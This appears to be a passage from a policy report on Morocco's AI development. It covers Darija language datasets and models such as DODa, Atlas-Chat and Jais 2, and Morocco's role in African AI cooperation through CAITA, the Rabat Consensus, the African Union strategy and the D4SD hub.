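The Darija Open Dataset, or DODa, began as a volunteer project that anyone could contribute to or download. Aissam Outchakoucht and Hamza Es-Samaali presented it in a paper in 2021, when it had more than 10,000 entries translating Darija into English. The second version, in 2024, had about 100,000 entries, including tens of thousands of sentences. The dataset contains verb forms and alternative spellings, in both Latin and Arabic letters. A hundred thousand entries is still very little for training a language model from scratch, which takes billions of words.

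Atlas-Chat, released in 2024, avoided this problem by starting from Gemma 2, Google's open model, which could already handle many languages. The team, mainly from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and its laboratory in France, trained the model further on about 458,000 examples of instructions and answers in Darija. Some examples came from existing collections, including part of DODa, and others were machine-generated or translated from English.

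On a test of general knowledge in Darija, the version with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored about 13 percentage points higher than an Arabic model with 13 billion. So a small model can do well in Darija if it has suitable data. But the team translated the test questions from English and Standard Arabic, so the test is a better measure of whether a model can answer exam questions in Darija than of whether it understands a farmer in the Rif.

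MBZUAI also worked on Jais 2, a family of Arabic models, with the Emirati company Inception and the American chip maker Cerebras. By August 2026 it was available in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Jais 2 covers Arabic and its dialects, and its developers trained it from scratch instead of adapting another company's model. This takes far more computing power than Atlas-Chat needed, and the Emirates could pay for it. The drawback for Morocco is that people in Abu Dhabi decide how much Darija goes into the training data and how to test the result.

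Morocco already has usable Darija technology because anyone can download these models, but it has less influence over how the technology develops. The AI ministry could build its planned national models by adapting an open model, as the Atlas-Chat team did, at a small fraction of the cost of a model like Jais 2. Recording speakers from different regions and paying people to check the answers would be harder, especially in Amazigh, where volunteers and foreign laboratories have left much more to do.

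## How did Morocco work with other African countries on AI?

Morocco has mainly offered other African countries meetings, training and advice on AI. The government's programmes for the continent do not appear to include shared computing power. The Rabat Consensus and the African Union's AI strategy, the two main documents from Mezzour's term, do not bind any state. Mezzour's ministry hosted the fair where many African officials met, but she seems to have had little part in the agreements specifically about AI.

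### The council of IT agencies

The first GITEX Africa, in 2023, drew 30 ministerial delegations from Africa and beyond, according to GITEX's *Cross-continent support of international governments catalyses new golden age*. Smart Africa trained ministers there and convened the Council of African IT Agencies (CAITA), which Ranjan (2023), in *Smart Africa and GITEX Africa to Host Ministerial Training*, described as Smart Africa's newest body. The council brings together the national agencies that carry out digital policy.

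Fifteen agencies attended the council's first meeting on 1 June 2023 and elected Morocco to the presidency, according to KBC's *ADD confirms Morocco's role at GITEX Africa 2026, renews its CAITA Presidency*. Morocco holds the post through its Digital Development Agency, whose director general chairs the meetings. As minister, Mezzour had some political responsibility for the agency's work, but she did not lead the council.

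The third meeting took place on 29 May 2024, the day Mezzour spoke of Africa as an AI power. Benamara (2024) reported in *Smart Africa and GITEX Africa Collaborate to Host Ministerial Peer Exchange* that Smart Africa had also arranged training for the agencies and a second exchange among ministers. Smart Africa's Lacina Koné wanted the council to promote cross-border projects and common digital standards, according to TechAfrica News (2024). Common standards can greatly help a small company. If Morocco and Senegal record business registrations in the same format, for example, a developer in Dakar can sell the same software in both countries.

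Progress has been slow. The council didn't start work on Africa's first guidelines for exchanging data across borders until July 2025, at a meeting in Rabat. Moho Amer's *GITEX Africa Morocco 2026* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the council renewed Morocco's presidency and reviewed a Moroccan plan for 2026 and 2027. CAITA is a consultative body, so its members don't have to follow the guidelines.

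### The Rabat forum and its Consensus

On 3 June 2024, AI Movement, the centre that Seghrouchni then headed, opened a High-Level Forum on AI in Rabat with UNESCO. Assahifa reported that more than 30 countries, about 15 of them African, sent representatives. Mohamed Methqal, who ran Morocco's agency for international cooperation, said English and Mandarin dominated the development of AI and asked for more work on African languages.

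UNESCO (2024) listed an adviser to the King and the Moroccan ministers of education, energy and youth among the dignitaries at the forum, but not Mezzour, whose portfolio was closer to AI than theirs. She may still have attended, but there is no sign that she had a role.

At the closing ceremony, Seghrouchni presented the "African Consensus of Rabat", and the participants approved it by acclamation, without a formal vote. It calls for joint action to make AI a force for economic change in the Global South. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Emerging African Dialogues on AI and Development* describes it as advocating both a "sovereign AI path" for the continent and international collaboration.

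The Consensus is not binding. Its full title includes "A Call to Action", and the participants included judges, artists and entrepreneurs, who cannot make commitments for their countries. UNESCO's accounts mention no budget, deadline or body to check on progress. The name "African" is also broad for a meeting that fewer than a third of the continent's states attended. The document can still influence willing governments, and Moroccan officials have often cited it since.

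In July, UNESCO (2024) summarised more specific recommendations from the forum's discussions. They include building infrastructure first, creating datasets in African languages and preventing skilled people from leaving Africa.

UNESCO, the Moroccan government and AI Movement signed a separate, more substantial agreement at the forum. It established AI Movement as a UNESCO "Category 2" centre, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Africa Adopts Consensus on Artificial Intelligence for the Continent*. The host country pays for and runs such a centre, while UNESCO lends its name and expertise. UNESCO had recognised AI Movement in November 2023 as the first centre of this kind for AI in Africa.

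The two organisations aim to train 5,000 African civil servants in AI and digital transformation within three years, or about 90 for each country on the continent. That many could help a small administration, if the courses are good and the places do not go mostly to Moroccans. The agreement took two years to reach, so the negotiations fell within Mezzour's term. UNESCO does not name the person who signed for the government, and it is not known whether Mezzour played any part.

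### What the African Union asks of its members

From 11 to 13 June 2024, African ministers in charge of communications examined the African Union's draft AI strategy by video conference. The Moroccan delegation told them that the planned Oracle cloud would benefit "toute la région" (the whole region), according to Machahid24, which does not name Mezzour. The ministers endorsed the strategy unanimously, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The Executive Council, made up of member states' ministers, adopted it in Accra on 18 and 19 July.

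The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) asks states to make non-personal data easier to share, and promotes regional data pools on subjects such as climate change. It also calls for investment in cloud services and powerful computers for research, and estimates that the continent's data centres meet only about a tenth of demand. It is less specific about languages. In education, for example, it calls for AI applications that can handle Africa's many languages.

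The strategy also identifies a conflict between sharing and sovereignty. Poor bandwidth and data-sovereignty rules make it difficult for African researchers to use computers abroad. Within Africa, Morocco's hosting rule for sensitive data could also stop a hospital in Rabat from contributing patient scans to a joint project in Kigali. The strategy therefore recommends that governments address localisation and cross-border transfers in their data policies. CAITA's guidelines could help if they specify which data may move and under what protection.

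The requests in the African Union's *Stratégie Continentale sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024) are not binding. The strategy mostly uses verbs such as "promote", "encourage" and "support". In the French text, the call to action "exhorte" (urges) the union's Commission, member states, companies and donors to act. It urges states to write national AI strategies and find money for them, and the Commission to prepare a five-year plan. The most ambitious proposal is an independent regional ethics committee to examine requests from research groups that want to build large AI systems. The committee could not stop a project unless states gave it that power.

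In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori expect the strategy to guide countries that are writing their own AI rules, which is probably its main value. The African Union can also make treaties, but its 2014 convention on cyber security and data protection took nine years to get the fifteen ratifications it needed, so a treaty on AI could easily be out of date before it took effect.

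### The AI council and D4SD

Under Seghrouchni, Morocco tried to take a leading part in a new AI council for Africa. Smart Africa held talks on the council in Rabat in February 2025, during a cyber security forum. According to MAP (2025), Seghrouchni said the choice of Rabat recognised Morocco's role in AI, citing the Rabat Consensus and the country's data centres. Njoya (2025) reported in *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* that Smart Africa's steering committee approved the council in Kigali on 3 April, and that its subjects include computing infrastructure, data governance and skills.

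Morocco did not get a seat on the Africa AI Council. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists seven ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe, and eight independent members, none of whom represents a Moroccan institution. This shows that other African states do not automatically treat Morocco as the continent's leader in AI, though it need not be a snub, since Smart Africa chose from more than 400 applicants and wanted a geographic balance. The independent members include managers from Google and Microsoft, even though the council is supposed to advance digital sovereignty.

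The council makes recommendations and has no power over governments. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* proposes that the council set up a permanent task force on AI safety, a subject that Morocco's programmes have treated mostly as a matter of ethics and good governance.

Morocco has more control over the Digital for Sustainable Development Hub, or D4SD, which it launched with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) in New York in September 2025. The hub is in Rabat and serves African and Arab states. UNDP (2025) gives its budget as $38 million over three years, of which Morocco provides $8 million and UNDP $1 million in kind, but does not say who will pay the other $29 million. Africa and the Arab states together have nearly 70 countries, so even the full budget comes to less than $200,000 per country a year. That could pay for advisers and courses,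 but not for much compute.

The activities listed on the D4SD Hub's website match this budget. They are assessments of countries' readiness for AI, training for officials, a marketplace linking governments with start-ups, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision. The Hub also plans open-source software and an Arab-African alliance for AI and data science, but the website does not list shared compute.

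The first three African pilot countries are Senegal, Malawi and Nigeria, according to the United Nations' *D4SD Hub* (2026), an automatic transcript of a round table in New York in June 2026. A senior UNDP official argued there that neighbouring countries can easily adopt Moroccan solutions because of "same languages, similar legal traditions, comparable fiscal realities". This argument fits Senegal, where French is the official language and the law follows the French model. It fits Malawi and Nigeria much less well, since both use English officially and inherited English common law, so D4SD will work there only if it adapts its tools to local needs.

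A Moroccan ambassador at the round table said that few African countries came to meetings on AI in New York, and that he could not explain their lack of interest. They may have small missions and other priorities, but a hub needs other countries to take part. Another participant wanted a joint research fund for Africa and the Arab world, modelled on the European Union's Horizon programme. Such a fund would give other countries a larger role than training does, because their researchers could choose problems and lead projects.

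### Hilale on who makes the rules

Omar Hilale, Morocco's ambassador to the UN, presented the international side of this policy at GITEX Africa in April 2026. He said that the question was no longer whether to govern AI but "who will set its rules, with what capacity, and for whose benefit". By his figures, Africa has 2.5 per cent of the world AI market and attracts 1.5 per cent of the investment. He argued that when technology advances faster than regulation, it mainly benefits those who already control the data, capital, talent and computing power. *Omar Hilale at GITEX Africa* (Bouzaroita, 2026) summed up the speech as a warning that a few rich nations, which the reporter called a "narrow group", are shaping the rules.

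Hilale asked for international cooperation on training, knowledge sharing and infrastructure financing. He also complained that AI forums from Paris to New Delhi overlapped without coordination. Africa has a similar problem, because a digital minister with a small staff may now have to follow CAITA, the AI council, D4SD and its planned alliance, and whatever bodies the African Union sets up under its strategy.

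Morocco has had some influence on global rules. In March 2024, while Mezzour was minister, it worked with the United States to lead the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, although such resolutions are mainly the work of diplomats. Whitehead (2026) reported in *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance* that, before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, Hilale again called for an inclusive global framework. During the Geneva meeting in July 2026, Seghrouchni opened talks with Nigeria's digital minister on an AI partnership, according to the government portal Maroc.ma.

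### Does a hub help its neighbours?

Mezzour presented Morocco as a regional digital hub, and the idea has outlasted her term. At the Rabat forum, Issam Lotfi of the Royal Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank founded by the King, proposed an African agency for AI development and suggested that Morocco host it. In *AI in Africa*, Lotfi (2024) also recommended pooling research and building sovereign African data centres, while accepting that even the technology giants lack total sovereignty in AI.

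The case for a hub is strongest for things other countries can copy. If Morocco develops a good course for civil servants or an open-source system for issuing permits, Senegal can use it without making Morocco worse off. Seghrouchni made a similar argument for open AI models, which each country can adapt to its own languages and laws. Some African countries can't afford their own research centre, so it makes sense for them to share one.

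The Oracle cloud is a weaker example. A company in Dakar can rent servers in Casablanca, which may be faster or cheaper than renting them in Europe, but it does so as a customer. Its data would then be subject to Moroccan law as well as American demands on Oracle. Senegal's government has moved its records to a data centre at home, and using a server in Morocco would mean keeping them abroad.

Hubs also compete for cloud infrastructure and skilled workers. A cloud company will not open a region in every African capital, and an engineer from Bamako who takes a job in Casablanca is no longer available in Mali. One aim of the Rabat forum was to stop skilled people from leaving Africa, but a successful hub can draw them away from neighbouring countries. Rwanda, Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa have their own ambitions and little reason to accept Morocco as the centre.

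So far Morocco's gains are easier to see than those of its partners. It has a working cloud region and a large annual fair, while other states have mostly received training places, advice and a say in consultative bodies. "South-South cooperation" is a fair description of the training and the D4SD pilots, though UN agencies help run both, but it poorly describes the hub as a whole, which is largely a plan to attract investment to Morocco. Reserving a share of computing time for researchers from other African countries would do more to support the claim of cooperation than another declaration.

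The United Arab Emirates is both Morocco's partner in the fair and a rival hub. It counts as a developing country in UN negotiations but is one of the richest in the world. At the 2024 fair, the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy arranged more than 56 meetings to persuade African companies and venture-capital investors to expand into Dubai, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy concludes its participation in GITEX Africa 2024*. African start-ups can benefit from these meetings, but Morocco is helping Dubai recruit the same companies that Morocco hopes to attract. Hilale said in 2026 that Marrakech was ready for a "truly Moroccan event" on AI. With such an event, Morocco could set the agenda and keep the income, but it would have to attract visitors without Dubai's brand and contacts.
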